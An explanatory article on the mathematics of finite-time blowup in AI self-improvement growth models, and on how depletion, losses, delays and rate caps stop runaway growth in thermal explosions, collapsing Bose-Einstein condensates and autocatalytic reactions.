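# Finite-time blowup in models of AI self-improvement, and what stops it in physical systems

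## What finite-time blowup is and which terms remove it

Finite-time blowup is growth so fast that the solution of the equation describing it reaches infinity at a finite time. Exponential growth never does this, because its doubling time is constant. Money at 5% interest doubles about every fourteen years, however large the sum becomes. Blowup needs a percentage growth rate that rises with size, fast enough that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Equations with this property appear in theories of explosions, self-accelerating chemical reactions, reactor power surges and human population, and in some models of artificial intelligence.

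The AI case rests on a feedback loop. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes it, AI systems that are good at AI research enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) put such loops into an economic growth model. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors produced a singularity (another word for blowup) within six years.

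Taken literally, a prediction of infinite growth by a finite date is absurd, and the modellers know it. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of these loops, people in the field typically expect the model to stop matching reality at some point before that date. It is easy to confuse whether the growth must end with how much growth happens first, but an answer to one question is a poor guide to the other.

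### Growth in proportion to a power of size

Let x be the size of whatever is growing and x' its rate of growth. The simplest family of self-feeding equations is

x' = kx^p,

where k is a positive constant and the exponent p measures how strongly size feeds back on growth. Write x₀ for the size at time zero.

With p = 1 the rate is proportional to size and the solution is the exponential x = x₀e^(kt). With p below 1 the feedback is weaker, and x grows only as a power of time, roughly t^(1/(1−p)): a straight line for p = 0, a quadratic for p = ½. With p above 1 the solution is

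x = [x₀^(1−p) − (p − 1)kt]^(−1/(p−1)).

The square bracket shrinks steadily and hits zero at a finite date, and since x is that bracket raised to a negative power, x becomes infinite there. The blowup date is

t* = 1 / [(p − 1) k x₀^(p−1)].

The product kx₀^(p−1) is the percentage growth rate at the start, so the time to blowup is 1 divided by the product of that rate and p − 1. A quantity growing at 10% a year today blows up in ten years if p = 2 and in a hundred years if p = 1.1.

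For p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a toy model of AI with this pattern, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In his model, computing speed first doubles in two years. The digital researchers who did the work then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The infinite series of doublings is complete after four years.

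The standard equation for AI software research reduces to the same power law, which is why so much of the debate is about the value of one exponent. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that if AI capability grows at least as fast as a power law with p above 1, it blows up no later than the date the formula gives.

### The general test

Power laws are a convenience, and nothing guarantees that a real feedback loop follows one. For the general equation x' = f(x), with f positive, there is an exact test. *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014) credits it to W. F. Osgood, in 1898, and Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, gives a modern statement. The solution blows up exactly when the integral of 1/f, from the starting value to infinity,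 is finite. The value of the integral is then the blowup date:

t* = ∫ dx / f(x), taken from x₀ to ∞.

Growing from x to x + dx at speed f(x) takes a time dx/f(x), and the integral adds up these times as x grows without bound. If the total is finite, x reaches infinity in finite time. Substituting f = kx^p into the integral gives the formula above. More generally, *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) lists as a sufficient condition for blowup that f eventually grows at least as fast as x^(1+κ) for some positive κ, however small.

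Growth can be faster than exponential without blowing up in finite time. If x' = x log x, the relative growth rate is log x, which rises without limit, so x eventually overtakes every exponential. But the time x takes to reach a given size is the integral of 1/(x log x), which is log log x plus a constant. That time grows without bound as x does, so x stays finite at every t. The solution is a double exponential, x = x₀^(e^t). Starting from x₀ = 2.718, it passes 1,600 at t = 2 and 500 million at t = 3. If the logarithm is squared, so that x' = x(log x)², the solution with the same starting value blows up at t = 1.

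Whether blowup occurs depends entirely on how f(x) behaves as x grows without bound. Changing f only above some enormous value of x can remove the infinity while leaving the path up to that value exactly the same. The objection that growth "cannot go on forever" is therefore easy to make and nearly always right, but it leaves open everything that happens below that value.

### Five kinds of limiting term

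A limiting term is part of the equation that is negligible at first but prevents blowup once x is large. The examples all start from growth of the form x² and fall into five kinds. Lower-case letters other than x and t are positive constants.

| Limiting term | Equation | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Depletion of a fixed stock S | x' = kx²(S − x) | A ceiling at S |
| A loss that grows faster than the gain | x' = ax² − bx³ | A ceiling at a/b, or a collapse |
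| A feedback that turns negative | x' = (a − bE)x², with E' = x | A peak, then a fall towards zero |
| A minimum delay T | x'(t) = f(x(t − T)) | Growth that may be exponential or faster, but is finite at every date |
| A cap c on the rate | x' = c once kx² exceeds c | Linear growth |

Depletion is the most familiar way blowup is removed. Growth converts a stock into x, as a fire consumes its fuel, and stops when the stock is gone. The equation has the same form as one in which a loss grows faster than the gain, because x²(a − bx) = ax² − bx³. The two curves can be identical while x rises, so measurements of x alone can't show which mechanism will stop the growth. After the rise, an empty stock allows no further growth, whereas a loss can hold x at the level where gain and loss balance for as long as the supply lasts. If the loss destroys the material that is growing, x doesn't plateau.

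The loss prevents blowup because it outgrows the gain. If the loss is only proportional to x, as in x' = x² − x/2 with x₀ = 1, blowup still occurs, but at t = 1.39 instead of t = 1. A proportional loss can prevent growth if x starts small enough (below 1/2 in this example), but it cannot halt growth that is already well under way.

A feedback that turns negative acts through a by-product of x, E in the table, that accumulates over time. While E is small, it has little effect. Once E passes a/b, the right-hand side of the equation for x becomes negative and x shrinks. Dividing the equation for x by the equation for E gives x = x₀ exp(aE − bE²/2), so x peaks at x₀ exp(a²/2b) and then falls back through its starting value towards zero. The height of the peak is exponentially sensitive to b, and halving b squares the factor by which x rises.

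A delay prevents blowup even if no resource runs short and nothing opposes growth. Suppose an improvement takes a time T to produce further improvement. During any stretch of length T, growth depends only on sizes that x had reached before the stretch began. Those are all finite, so x is still finite at the end of the stretch, and the same argument applies to every later stretch. This holds for any f, however steep. How fast x grows then depends on how much each trip around the loop adds. A fixed amount per trip gives linear growth, and a fixed percentage gives exponential growth. If x grows by its own square on each trip, it runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, which is double exponential growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that blowup in AI requires the time for one trip, the generation time, to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many trips to fit into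 a finite period.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a more specific limit from a model in which gains feed back after a fixed delay τ. Let R be the ratio of the feedback's strength to the rate at which research gets harder. When R is above 1, a small gain amplifies itself at a rate that approaches (ln R)/τ as research effort grows. For R = 2 and a six-month delay, that limit is one doubling every six months. More effort cannot push the rate past the limit unless R rises or the delay gets shorter.

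A delay prevents blowup only if all the feedback takes at least some minimum time to return. A positive average delay is not enough. Ichida studies growth that depends on a memory of the past in which older values count exponentially less. The average delay is positive, but solutions still blow up when growth follows the remembered total raised to a power greater than one, presumably because some of the feedback returns almost at once.

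Growth becomes linear when it reaches a cap on its absolute speed x', and exponential when it reaches a cap on its percentage rate x'/x. Several limits can also take effect in turn. In the scenario that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds plausible, growth speeds up while the generation time shrinks, settles into a fast exponential when the generation time can shrink no further, and later levels off at some ceiling.

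### A loss that outruns the gain: collapsing condensates

The clearest laboratory example of a faster-growing loss is in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that nearly all its atoms share one quantum state and move as a single wave. Experimenters can make the atoms repel or attract one another by adjusting a magnetic field. They express the strength of this interaction as a length, positive for repulsion and negative for attraction, in units of a₀, the radius of a hydrogen atom.

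If the atoms attract each other, the cloud tends to shrink, and only its kinetic energy opposes this. Tamura and Hung (2026), in *Attractive Multidimensional Condensates*, explain why kinetic energy fails to stop the shrinking in three dimensions. Halving the cloud's width multiplies the kinetic energy by four but the energy of attraction by eight, so below some width the energy of attraction is always larger. A trap can keep a small condensate stable, but one with more than a critical number of atoms collapses.

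The idealised equation for this process includes only the spreading of the wave and the attraction between pairs of atoms, and it predicts infinite density. *Scaling Laws Governing the Collapse of a Bose-Einstein Condensate* (Morris, Ho and colleagues, 2024) describes how, near the end of the collapse, the density at the centre rises as 1/(t* − t), just as the solution of x' = kx² does.

The idealised equation omits collisions among three atoms at once. In such a collision, two of the atoms bind into a molecule, and the energy this releases throws the molecule and the third atom out of the trap. The rate of these losses is proportional to the cube of the density, so the real process resembles ax² − bx³. According to the scaling argument in Morris and colleagues, the loss takes hold at a density proportional to the strength of the attraction divided by the strength of the loss, which matches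 the crossover in the table.

*Dynamics of collapsing and exploding Bose-Einstein condensates* (Donley, Claussen and colleagues, 2001) reports such a collapse in rubidium atoms at about three billionths of a degree above absolute zero. The team prepared condensates of some 6,000 or 15,000 atoms with almost no force between them, then switched on an attraction within a tenth of a millisecond. At a scattering length of −30 a₀, nothing visible happened for 3.7 ± 0.5 milliseconds, and then atoms abruptly began to disappear. The decay time averaged 2.8 milliseconds over a range of attractions. About 20% of the atoms flew out in a burst. Another 40% under weak attraction, or 70% under strong attraction, went missing without reaching the detector. The remaining atoms, roughly 40% under weak attraction and 10% under strong, survived as a wildly oscillating condensate for more than a second. This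 remnant often contained more atoms than the critical number that was supposed to be stable.

*Quantum depletion of collapsing Bose-Einstein condensates* points out that a long quiet period followed by sudden loss is what should happen when density rises as 1/(t* − t) and the loss that limits it grows as the cube of density. When 90% of the time to t* has passed, the density has risen tenfold and the loss rate a thousandfold. At 99%, the density has risen a hundredfold and the loss rate a millionfold.

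Still, the 2001 data do not establish that three-atom loss stopped the collapse. Donley and colleagues estimated that the average density had risen by only 50% when the atoms began to vanish, far too little to explain the loss. They also saw thin jets of atoms when they interrupted the collapse, and took these as signs of narrow spikes of much higher density. Simulations with a three-atom loss term reproduced most of the observations but overestimated the waiting time by almost 100%. *Hartree-Fock-Bogoliubov Model and Simulation of Attractive and Repulsive Bose-Einstein Condensates* (2011) argues that three-atom losses were inconsequential in that experiment.

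Later experiments fit the simple account better. *Bosenova and three-body loss in a Rb-85 Bose-Einstein condensate* (Altin, Dennis and colleagues, 2011) reports a repeat of the collapse with 40,000 rubidium atoms at more than ten times the initial density. The measured waiting times agreed with the equation that includes three-atom loss. In simulations with a loss coefficient above 10⁻²⁷ cm⁶/s, the cloud lost atoms so early that it never imploded. Matching the sudden loss measured at a scattering length of −8.4 a₀ required a coefficient at least twenty times smaller, which lets the density rise by several orders of magnitude before the loss halts it. The density stays finite in both cases, but the cloud collapses only with the smaller coefficient.

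*Observation of Weak Collapse in a Bose-Einstein Condensate* (Eigen, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) reports that strengthening the attraction between potassium atoms could reduce the share of atoms destroyed in a single collapse. With stronger attraction, the cloud reaches a higher density in a smaller region before atom loss stops the collapse, and that region contains fewer atoms. For potassium at −0.3 a₀, the simulations of Morris and colleagues give a peak of about 40,000 atoms per cubic micrometre, and more at stronger attractions. A cloud of 200,000 atoms filling the 30-micrometre box of the 2016 experiment averages about ten atoms per cubic micrometre. The loss term therefore limits the rise in density to several thousandfold, when it would otherwise be infinite.

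### How much growth comes first

Simple arithmetic gives the same picture. Take x' = x² with x = 1 at the start. The solution is x = 1/(1 − t), and blowup comes at t = 1. Now add a ceiling at 1,000, so that x' = x²(1 − x/1000). The limiting term begins as a correction of one part in a thousand. Integrating gives the time at which x reaches any level below the ceiling:

t = 1 − 1/x + (1/1000) ln[999x / (1000 − x)].

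For x = 500 this is 0.998 + 0.0069, or about 1.005. Without the ceiling, x would have reached 500 at t = 0.998. The ceiling therefore prevents the infinity but delays a 500-fold rise by less than 1%. The percentage growth rate rises until x reaches 500, where it is 250 times its starting value, and then falls.

The table adds three other ways to limit growth in the same equation, with different effects. The first caps the percentage growth rate at ten times its starting value, the second caps the absolute speed of growth at a thousand times its starting value, and the third makes growth happen in rounds of length 0.1, each adding 0.1x².

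| Brake on x' = x² | x reaches 10 | x reaches 500 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.998 | Infinite at t = 1 |
| Ceiling at 1,000 | 0.902 | 1.005 | Levels off |
| Percentage rate at most 10 times the start | 0.900 | 1.29 | Exponential |
| Speed at most 1,000 times the start | 0.900 | 1.44 | Linear |
| Rounds of length 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Faster than exponential |

The exact figures depend on the sizes chosen for the caps and the rounds, but the contrast does not require fine tuning. A distant ceiling takes effect only when almost all the time before blowup has passed, so it adds very little time to the climb. A cap or a delay can start to bind when x is still small, stretching out the growth that the idealised equation packs into the last instant. In the version with rounds, x is only about 6 at t = 1, when the idealised equation makes it infinite. Five rounds later it is above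 16,000. The delay postpones the growth by half a unit of time without reducing the eventual size.

The ceiling's height determines how much x can grow, but has little effect on how long x takes to get halfway to it. With the ceiling lowered from 1,000 to 10, x reaches half of it at t = 1.02, after a fivefold rise. With it raised to a million, x reaches half of it at t = 1.00001, after a 500,000-fold rise.

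## Thermal explosions: heat loss and fuel consumption

A thermal explosion can start without a spark, because the reaction releases heat, the heat raises the temperature, and the higher temperature speeds up the reaction. In 1884 the Dutch chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff explained ignition as a competition between this feedback loop and the loss of heat to the surroundings. The idea had no clear mathematical form until 1927–28, when the Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov gave it one without knowing of van 't Hoff's account. Semenov (1942) recalls in *Thermal Theory of Combustion and Explosion* that he had been studying how electrical insulators fail. Current heats an insulator, a hotter insulator conducts more current, and above some voltage the material heats up until it melts. Conductivity and reaction speed rise with temperature according to the same law, so he could apply the same calculation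 to explosions.

### Heating against cooling

That law, named after the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, makes the reaction rate proportional to e^(−E/RT). Here T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant and E is the activation energy, roughly the energy that molecules need in order to react. Let T₀ be the temperature of the vessel's walls, and measure the temperature excess inside the vessel by

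θ = E(T − T₀) / (RT₀²).

While the temperature excess is small, the reaction runs about e^θ times as fast as at T₀, so each unit of θ multiplies the rate by about 2.7. With walls at 600 K and an activation energy of 100 kilojoules per mole, one unit of θ is about 30 K.

Semenov assumed that the contents of the vessel mix so well that they share one temperature. The reaction then heats them in proportion to e^θ, and the walls cool them in proportion to θ. With a suitable unit of time,

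θ' = e^θ − θ/ψ.

The constant ψ is the Semenov number. It is the rate at which the reaction releases heat at the wall temperature, divided by the rate at which the walls remove heat when θ = 1. A faster reaction or a larger vessel raises ψ, and better cooling lowers it.

The temperature is steady where heating equals cooling, which requires ψ = θe^(−θ). The right-hand side has slope (1 − θ)e^(−θ), so it peaks at θ = 1, where it equals 1/e, or about 0.368. If ψ is larger than that, heating exceeds cooling at every temperature and the mixture runs away.

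If ψ is smaller, there are two steady temperatures, such as θ = 0.49 and θ = 1.78 for ψ = 0.3. A mixture slightly above the lower temperature loses heat faster than it produces it and cools back down, while a mixture slightly above the upper temperature keeps heating. *Theory of deflagration and fronts of tunneling in molecular magnets* (2012) applies the same diagram to magnetic crystals that release heat as their magnetisation decays. With good enough cooling, the crystal settles at the lower temperature, but heating it past the upper temperature still sets off a runaway.

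Cooling in this model is a proportional loss, like the term x/2 in the earlier example x' = x² − x/2, so it can prevent a runaway but cannot halt one that is well under way. It can also greatly delay one. Without cooling, θ becomes infinite after one unit of time. With ψ just 1% above the critical value, this takes about fifteen units, because the temperature stays for a long time near θ = 1, where heating and cooling almost cancel. In his Nobel lecture, *Some problems relating to chain reactions and to the theory of combustion*, Semenov (1956) mentions delays of several minutes or even hours. He also stresses that the ignition temperature depends on pressure, composition and heat loss at the walls, so it is not a fixed property of a substance.

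### Conduction and critical size

Semenov's student David Frank-Kamenetskii treated the opposite extreme, a material in which nothing stirs and heat escapes only by conduction. The centre is then the hottest part. For a slab with both faces at the wall temperature, a steady temperature profile must satisfy

d²θ/dx² = −δe^θ,

where x is the distance from the middle as a fraction of the half-thickness. The Frank-Kamenetskii number δ compares the heating by the reaction with the removal of heat by conduction, and it grows as the square of the slab's thickness. Above a critical δ the equation has no solution that meets the conditions at both faces, so no steady state exists. Cartwright (2020), in *Thermo-kinetic explosions*, gives the critical values as 0.88 for a slab, 2.00 for a long cylinder and 3.32 for a sphere, measuring the cylinder and the sphere by their radius.

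Buckmaster and Ludford (1980), in *Mathematical Theory of Laminar Combustion XII*, explain that heat production grows with volume while heat loss grows with surface area. A pile that is safe when small can therefore become dangerous as it gets larger. They list damp wood chips, wool and compost among the materials that heat themselves, and cite Joseph Conrad's story "Youth", in which a cargo of coal catches fire on a slow voyage.

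Sánchez-Rodriguez, Farjas and Roura measured such a critical size in *The Critical Condition for Thermal Explosion in an Isoperibolic System* by heating yttrium trifluoroacetate powder in crucibles five millimetres across. At 290 °C, 35 milligrams decomposed smoothly, but 38 milligrams produced the abrupt step that marks a runaway. Their simulation put the threshold between 41 and 42 milligrams. At 280 °C, no sample ran away. They also estimated that a film of such material must be at least about 0.4 millimetres thick to explode, even under the most favourable assumptions, because a thinner film loses heat too quickly.

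### Fuel puts a ceiling on the temperature

Without cooling, Semenov's equation becomes θ' = e^θ. Starting from θ = 0, the solution is θ = −ln(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. This equation ignores fuel consumption, an omission that Ball and Gray (2012) call the "infinite pool approximation" in *Thermal instability and runaway criteria*.

To include fuel, let c be the fraction that remains. Let B be the value θ would reach if all the fuel burned and none of the heat escaped. For the simplest kind of reaction, whose rate is proportional to the remaining fuel,

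θ' = c e^θ and c' = −c e^θ / B.

Multiplying the second equation by B and adding it to the first gives θ' + Bc' = 0, so θ + Bc never changes. At the start θ = 0 and c = 1, which fixes the constant:

θ + Bc = B.

This is conservation of energy. Burning a tenth of the fuel always raises θ by a tenth of B. Since c cannot fall below zero, θ cannot pass B. Putting c = 1 − θ/B into the first equation gives

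θ' = (1 − θ/B)e^θ,

which is growth towards a ceiling, with an exponential in place of the square used earlier. In the 600 K example, B = 10 stands for a rise of 300 K and B = 50 for a rise of 1,500 K.

| | B = 10 | B = 50 | Unlimited fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel gone when θ = 1 | 10% | 2% | None |
| Time at which θ = 5 | 1.113 | 1.013 | 0.993 |
| Fastest heating, relative to the start | 810 times | 4 × 10¹⁹ times | No maximum |
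| Final temperature excess | 10 | 50 | Infinite at t = 1 |

Fuel consumption delays the rise to θ = 5 by about 12% when B = 10 and by 2% when B = 50. The mixture with more energy in its fuel gets hotter, and it reaches θ = 5 slightly sooner because it has used a smaller share of its fuel at any given temperature. Heating is fastest at θ = B − 1, when 1/B of the fuel is left, so the temperature rise keeps accelerating until 90% of the fuel is gone for B = 10 and 98% for B = 50.

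### An infinity that comes partly from an approximation

No real mixture speeds up its heating by a factor of 4 × 10¹⁹. The number comes from using e^θ far outside the range where it approximates the Arrhenius law. Without the approximation, the factor by which temperature speeds up the reaction is

exp[θ / (1 + εθ)], with ε = RT₀/E.

For small θ the factor is close to e^θ, but as θ grows it levels off at e^(1/ε), because at very high temperatures nearly all the molecules have enough energy to react and further heating hardly changes the rate.

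A worked case in *Analytical solutions of the Arrhenius-Semenov problem for constant volume burn* (Craven, 2023) shows how large the error can be. The mixture starts at 800 K and burns without losing heat until it reaches 4,000 K, and E/R is 6,000 K. One unit of θ is then 107 K, so B = 30. At the final temperature, the approximation multiplies the initial rate by e³⁰, or about ten trillion. The Arrhenius law multiplies it by e⁶, or about 400, and could not multiply it by more than about 1,800 at any temperature.

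The course of the explosion also changes. Craven's formula for the simplest reaction gives times of 1.14 for the first tenth of the fuel to burn, 1.57 for half and 1.93 for 99%, in units of the time θ' = e^θ takes to blow up. With the exponential in place of the Arrhenius law, half the fuel has burned by 1.04. The runaway still occurs between a slow start and a slow burn-out, but it takes up a sizeable part of the total time rather than just an instant at the end.

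So a mixture with unlimited fuel would not blow up in finite time either. Its heating rate would approach a constant and its temperature would eventually rise linearly, like growth under a cap on absolute speed. The infinity at t = 1 requires both unlimited fuel and an exponential rate. Correcting either simplification removes the infinity, but only the limit on fuel gives the temperature a ceiling.

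The bounded rate can also remove the threshold. Sánchez-Rodriguez and colleagues show that when ε exceeds 1/4, Semenov's balance has a steady state however weak the cooling, so there is no critical point. For most real reactions, they put ε between 0.01 and 0.1, where the threshold still exists and the exponential describes the early heating fairly well.

### How fuel consumption blurs the threshold

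When the equations include both cooling and fuel consumption, every mixture eventually burns out and returns to the temperature of the vessel walls. Semenov's criterion identifies an explosion by the disappearance of a steady state. It no longer separates explosions from slow burning, because the only steady state is now the burnt-out mixture at wall temperature, which exists for every value of ψ.

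Boddington and colleagues (1983), in *Thermal Explosions with Extensive Reactant Consumption*, therefore looked at the peak temperature. In their calculations, the temperature excess rises to a maximum, θ*, and then decays. This maximum goes from low to high as ψ increases, without a jump. They defined the critical ψ as the value at which the curve of θ* against ψ is steepest. They argue that experimenters already use something close to this definition implicitly, because they look for the conditions under which a small change makes the greatest difference.

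By this definition the critical Semenov number can be two or three times the classical 1/e, depending on B. When B is very large, the curve of peak temperatures is almost a step, and the critical value is close to 1/e. For B above about 50, the results agree with earlier approximate formulas for the shift from 1/e. They depart from those formulas as B falls from 50 to 4, a range that occurs in dilute gases and in solids of low reactivity.

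The physicist Philip Thomas derived one of those formulas. In it, fuel consumption raises the critical value by a fraction of about 2.85/B^(2/3) for the simplest reaction and large B, which is 21% at B = 50 and 3% at B = 1,000. Thomas (1959), in *The Effect of Reactant Consumption on the Induction Period and Critical Condition*, found that the effect was about twice as large as Frank-Kamenetskii had calculated. For fibre insulating board, fuel consumption also significantly changed the delay before ignition, except at about twice the classical critical value or above.

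Other researchers define the threshold differently. Some look for an upward bend in the temperature curve before its peak. Sánchez-Rodriguez and colleagues require the ratio of heat production to heat loss to pass through a maximum above one. They compared several definitions and found that they disagreed significantly only when B was below 25 or ε was near 0.1. In those cases slow burning changes gradually into explosion, so the dividing line is partly a convention.

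Gray disputes that the sharp threshold disappears. *Critical behaviour in chemically reacting systems* objects that the usual derivation of Semenov's equation from the equations with fuel is incorrect because it stretches the time scale infinitely. The second part of that work solves a model that includes fuel consumption from the outset. Its critical conditions are identical to Semenov's, and the temperature histories change discontinuously at those conditions, even though they all return to the surrounding temperature. But this discontinuity comes from the simplified model. In the equations above, with a finite B, a small enough change in ψ always produces a small change in the peak.

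The dispute matters little when the fuel can release a lot of heat. Novozhilov (2018), in *Kinetic effects in thermal explosion with oscillating ambient conditions*, studied a slab in surroundings that alternately warm and cool. At the equivalent of B = 200, fuel consumption barely changed the boundary between safe and explosive conditions for the two simplest reaction types.

### Limits on starting and limits on size

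When B is large, heat loss determines whether a runaway starts, and the fuel limits how hot the mixture can get. Suppose two vessels hold the same mixture with B = 50, but ψ is 0.3 in one and far above the threshold in the other. Both burn all their fuel and release the same amount of heat. In the vessel with ψ = 0.3, θ never exceeds 0.49, a rise of about 15 K in the 600 K example, and the fuel lasts for dozens of time units. In the other, the temperature climbs most of the way to 1,500 K above the wall temperature before cooling has much effect.

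An observer who knew only the amount of fuel could not predict which of these will happen, and one who knew only that a vessel was past the threshold could not predict how hot it will get. Sánchez-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated a 56-milligram sample, well above the critical mass, and its hottest point came within 30 °C of the 602 °C that the fuel's energy allowed.

The same distinction applies to claims about limits to AI progress. If software efficiency has a maximum, it acts like the limited supply of fuel, bounding the total gain without making a runaway any less likely to begin. An obstacle that outweighs the feedback from the start would act like cooling, because it would prevent the runaway from beginning.

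When the fuel holds little heat, it can run out early enough to prevent an explosion. Lasseigne and Olmstead (1987), in *Ignition of a Combustible Solid with Reactant Consumption*, modelled a solid that an outside source heats at its surface. They combined the properties of the solid and the heating into one parameter, which is large when the reaction gives off little heat. For the simplest reaction, the temperature in their equation blows up when the parameter is below 1.089. Above that value, most of the fuel near the surface burns before it has released enough heat to sustain a runaway. In well-mixed vessels, depletion can prevent an explosion when B is small. According to earlier work that Sánchez-Rodriguez and colleagues cite, the simplest reaction cannot run away if B is below about 4, even when ε is negligible.

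Fuel depletion ends a thermal explosion for good in a closed vessel, but in a reactor that is fed continuously, it ends only one temperature surge, and the incoming fuel can bring on another. Ball and Gray re-examined two published safety analyses of such reactors, one making nitroglycerine and the other the explosive RDX. Both analyses had relied on a steady heat balance. When Ball and Gray followed temperature and concentration over time, they found conditions under which the temperature surged repeatedly. In one simulation of the RDX reactor, it peaked at 317 K, although other heat-releasing reactions take over above about 300 K.

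A limit on fuel also doesn't guarantee safety, because the limit can be far above what the surroundings can withstand. Cartwright recounts the destruction of the petrol barge *Warwick* in London on 24 September 1920. Workers had pumped out the barge's tank, mopped it with rags and steamed it. The next morning a welder's flame pierced the top of the tank, and the explosion killed seven men. The flame lit the vapour directly, so Semenov's threshold did not apply, but the fuel was limited. The factory inspector calculated that one and a half cubic feet of liquid petrol, about 0.02% of the tank's volume, was enough to fill the tank with a violently explosive mixture. A film less than 1/450 of an inch thick across the bottom would have supplied that much.

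## Autocatalytic reactions and self-copying molecules

A reaction can also run away at constant temperature if one of its products speeds up its own production. The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald named this effect autocatalysis in 1890. The heat that drives a thermal explosion leaks out through the vessel walls, but the product that drives autocatalysis stays inside, so a closed vessel has no counterpart to cooling. Schuster (2019), in *What is special about autocatalysis?*, points out that the reaction cannot start unless some of the product is already present.

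### Where the infinity comes from

Theorists often use the model reaction A + 2B → 3B, in which two molecules of B meet one molecule of A and turn it into a third B. Write a and b for the two concentrations, and a₀ and b₀ for their starting values. The reaction runs at the rate

b' = kab².

If there is so much A that its concentration barely changes, a can be replaced by a₀. This gives b' = ka₀b², which has the same form as x' = kx² and blows up at

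t* = 1 / (ka₀b₀).

But every new B uses up one A. The atoms only change places, so a + b keeps its starting value, c = a₀ + b₀, and the rate is really

b' = k(c − b)b².

This is the depletion equation again, with a ceiling of c. The concentration of B follows an S-shaped curve and rises fastest when b reaches two-thirds of c.

The infinity therefore came from holding a fixed, since both equations have the same k and the same power of b. Keeping a at a₀ while the reaction runs would require adding fresh A at the rate ka₀b², which becomes infinite at t*. A very large stock of A raises the maximum value of b but leaves it finite.

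Schuster considers the single-step reaction unrealistic because three molecules very rarely collide at the same time. Real reactions can produce similar rate laws through a sequence of simpler steps.

### Iodate and arsenous acid

One of these reactions takes place in a solution of iodate and arsenous acid. Here, iodide is B and iodate is A. In the first step, one iodate ion reacts with five iodide ions to form three molecules of iodine. Arsenous acid then quickly converts the three iodine molecules into six iodide ions. Each round turns five iodide ions into six and uses up one iodate ion.

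The slower first step determines the overall rate. *Instabilities in propagating reaction-diffusion fronts of the iodate-arsenous acid reaction* (Horváth and Showalter, 1995) gives that step's rate with one term proportional to the iodide concentration and another proportional to its square. With the paper's constants, the squared term is larger above 10 micromoles of iodide per litre.

Their mixture contained 4.8 millimoles of iodate per litre at pH 2.35. If it started with 10 micromoles of iodide per litre and iodate stayed at its initial level, the rate law would make iodide infinite after about 27 minutes. When the calculation includes the consumption of iodate, half the iodate is gone 13 seconds after that point and 99% within 40 seconds, by which time iodide has risen about 480-fold. As in the earlier example with a ceiling at 1,000, the idealised equation accurately predicts when the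 surge happens but not how large it is.

The blowup time depends strongly on the initial amount of iodide. With a hundredth as much, it moves to about three hours. The linear term dominates at first, so the percentage growth rate would rise by only about a tenth over the first hour and a half. Anyone fitting a curve to data from that period would probably call the growth exponential.

Hanna, Saul and Showalter (1982), in *Detailed Studies of Propagating Fronts in the Iodate Oxidation of Arsenous Acid*, followed the reaction at 25 °C with an iodide-sensitive electrode. They used 5.0 millimoles of iodate per litre and more than enough arsenous acid. Each iodate ion ends up as one iodide ion, so iodide should have levelled off at 5.0 millimoles per litre. In a stirred mixture it levelled off about 8% higher, which they attributed to experimental error.

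When they cut the arsenous acid to 4.65 millimoles, iodide peaked at 1.1 millimoles and then fell instead of levelling off. Arsenous acid ran short before iodate did, and the leftover iodate kept turning iodide into iodine with too little arsenous acid to turn it back. Both experiments had the same feedback loop, but whether iodide levelled off or collapsed depended on which reactant ran out first.

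### Three growth laws for molecules that copy themselves

Chemistry fixes the power of the feedback in the iodate reaction, but in systems of self-copying molecules the power depends on what the copies do after they form. A self-copying molecule is a template that holds smaller pieces side by side until they join to form a new template. *The monetary growth order* traces the practice of classifying these systems by their power to the chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster. Piñero and Solé (2017) set out the three standard cases in *Nonequilibrium entropic bounds for Darwinian replicators*. In the table, x is the total amount of the self-copying molecule, and the supply of pieces is unlimited.

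| Growth law | Equation | When it arises | Percentage growth rate after a hundredfold rise in x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parabolic | x' = k√x | Copies stick to their templates | A tenth of what it was |
| Exponential | x' = kx | Copies separate and work independently | Unchanged |
| Hyperbolic | x' = kx² | Copying one molecule takes the help of another | A hundred times what it was |

Only hyperbolic growth blows up in finite time. Parabolic growth, the p = ½ case, is named for its quadratic curve. That curve also bends upwards, so acceleration alone is not evidence of exponential growth, let alone of a power above one.

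### How sticking together lowers the power

The square root comes from the balance between free and paired molecules. A template and its fresh copy fit together, and while they are paired neither can guide further copying. Let f be the concentration of free molecules and d the concentration of pairs. Pairs form at a rate proportional to f² and fall apart at a rate proportional to d, so if both processes are fast they settle at f² = Kd, where the constant K is large for weak binding. If nearly all the molecules are paired, the total x is about 2d, and

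f = √(Kx/2).

Only free molecules make copies, so x' is proportional to f and therefore to √x. The total has to quadruple for the number of free molecules to double.

Chemists call this product inhibition. It sets in gradually as the molecules become crowded. When x is a hundredth of K, 98% of the molecules are free and growth is nearly exponential, but by the time x reaches a hundred times K, only 7% are free and growth is nearly parabolic.

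When ingredients are depleted in x' = kax, growth slows as their supply a falls, but at any given supply the rate is still proportional to x, so replenishing them restores the original growth rate. Replenishing ingredients does not restore exponential growth under product inhibition, because the shortage is of free templates, and the growth rate remains proportional to the square root of x even when ingredients are abundant.

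Lowering the exponent in the growth rate can also prevent a blowup without capping growth. Suppose copying takes two free molecules, so that the rate is proportional to f². If the products stick together in pairs, f² is proportional to x, and growth is exponential instead of hyperbolic. In models of AI research, the exponent falls in a similar way when ideas get steadily harder to find.

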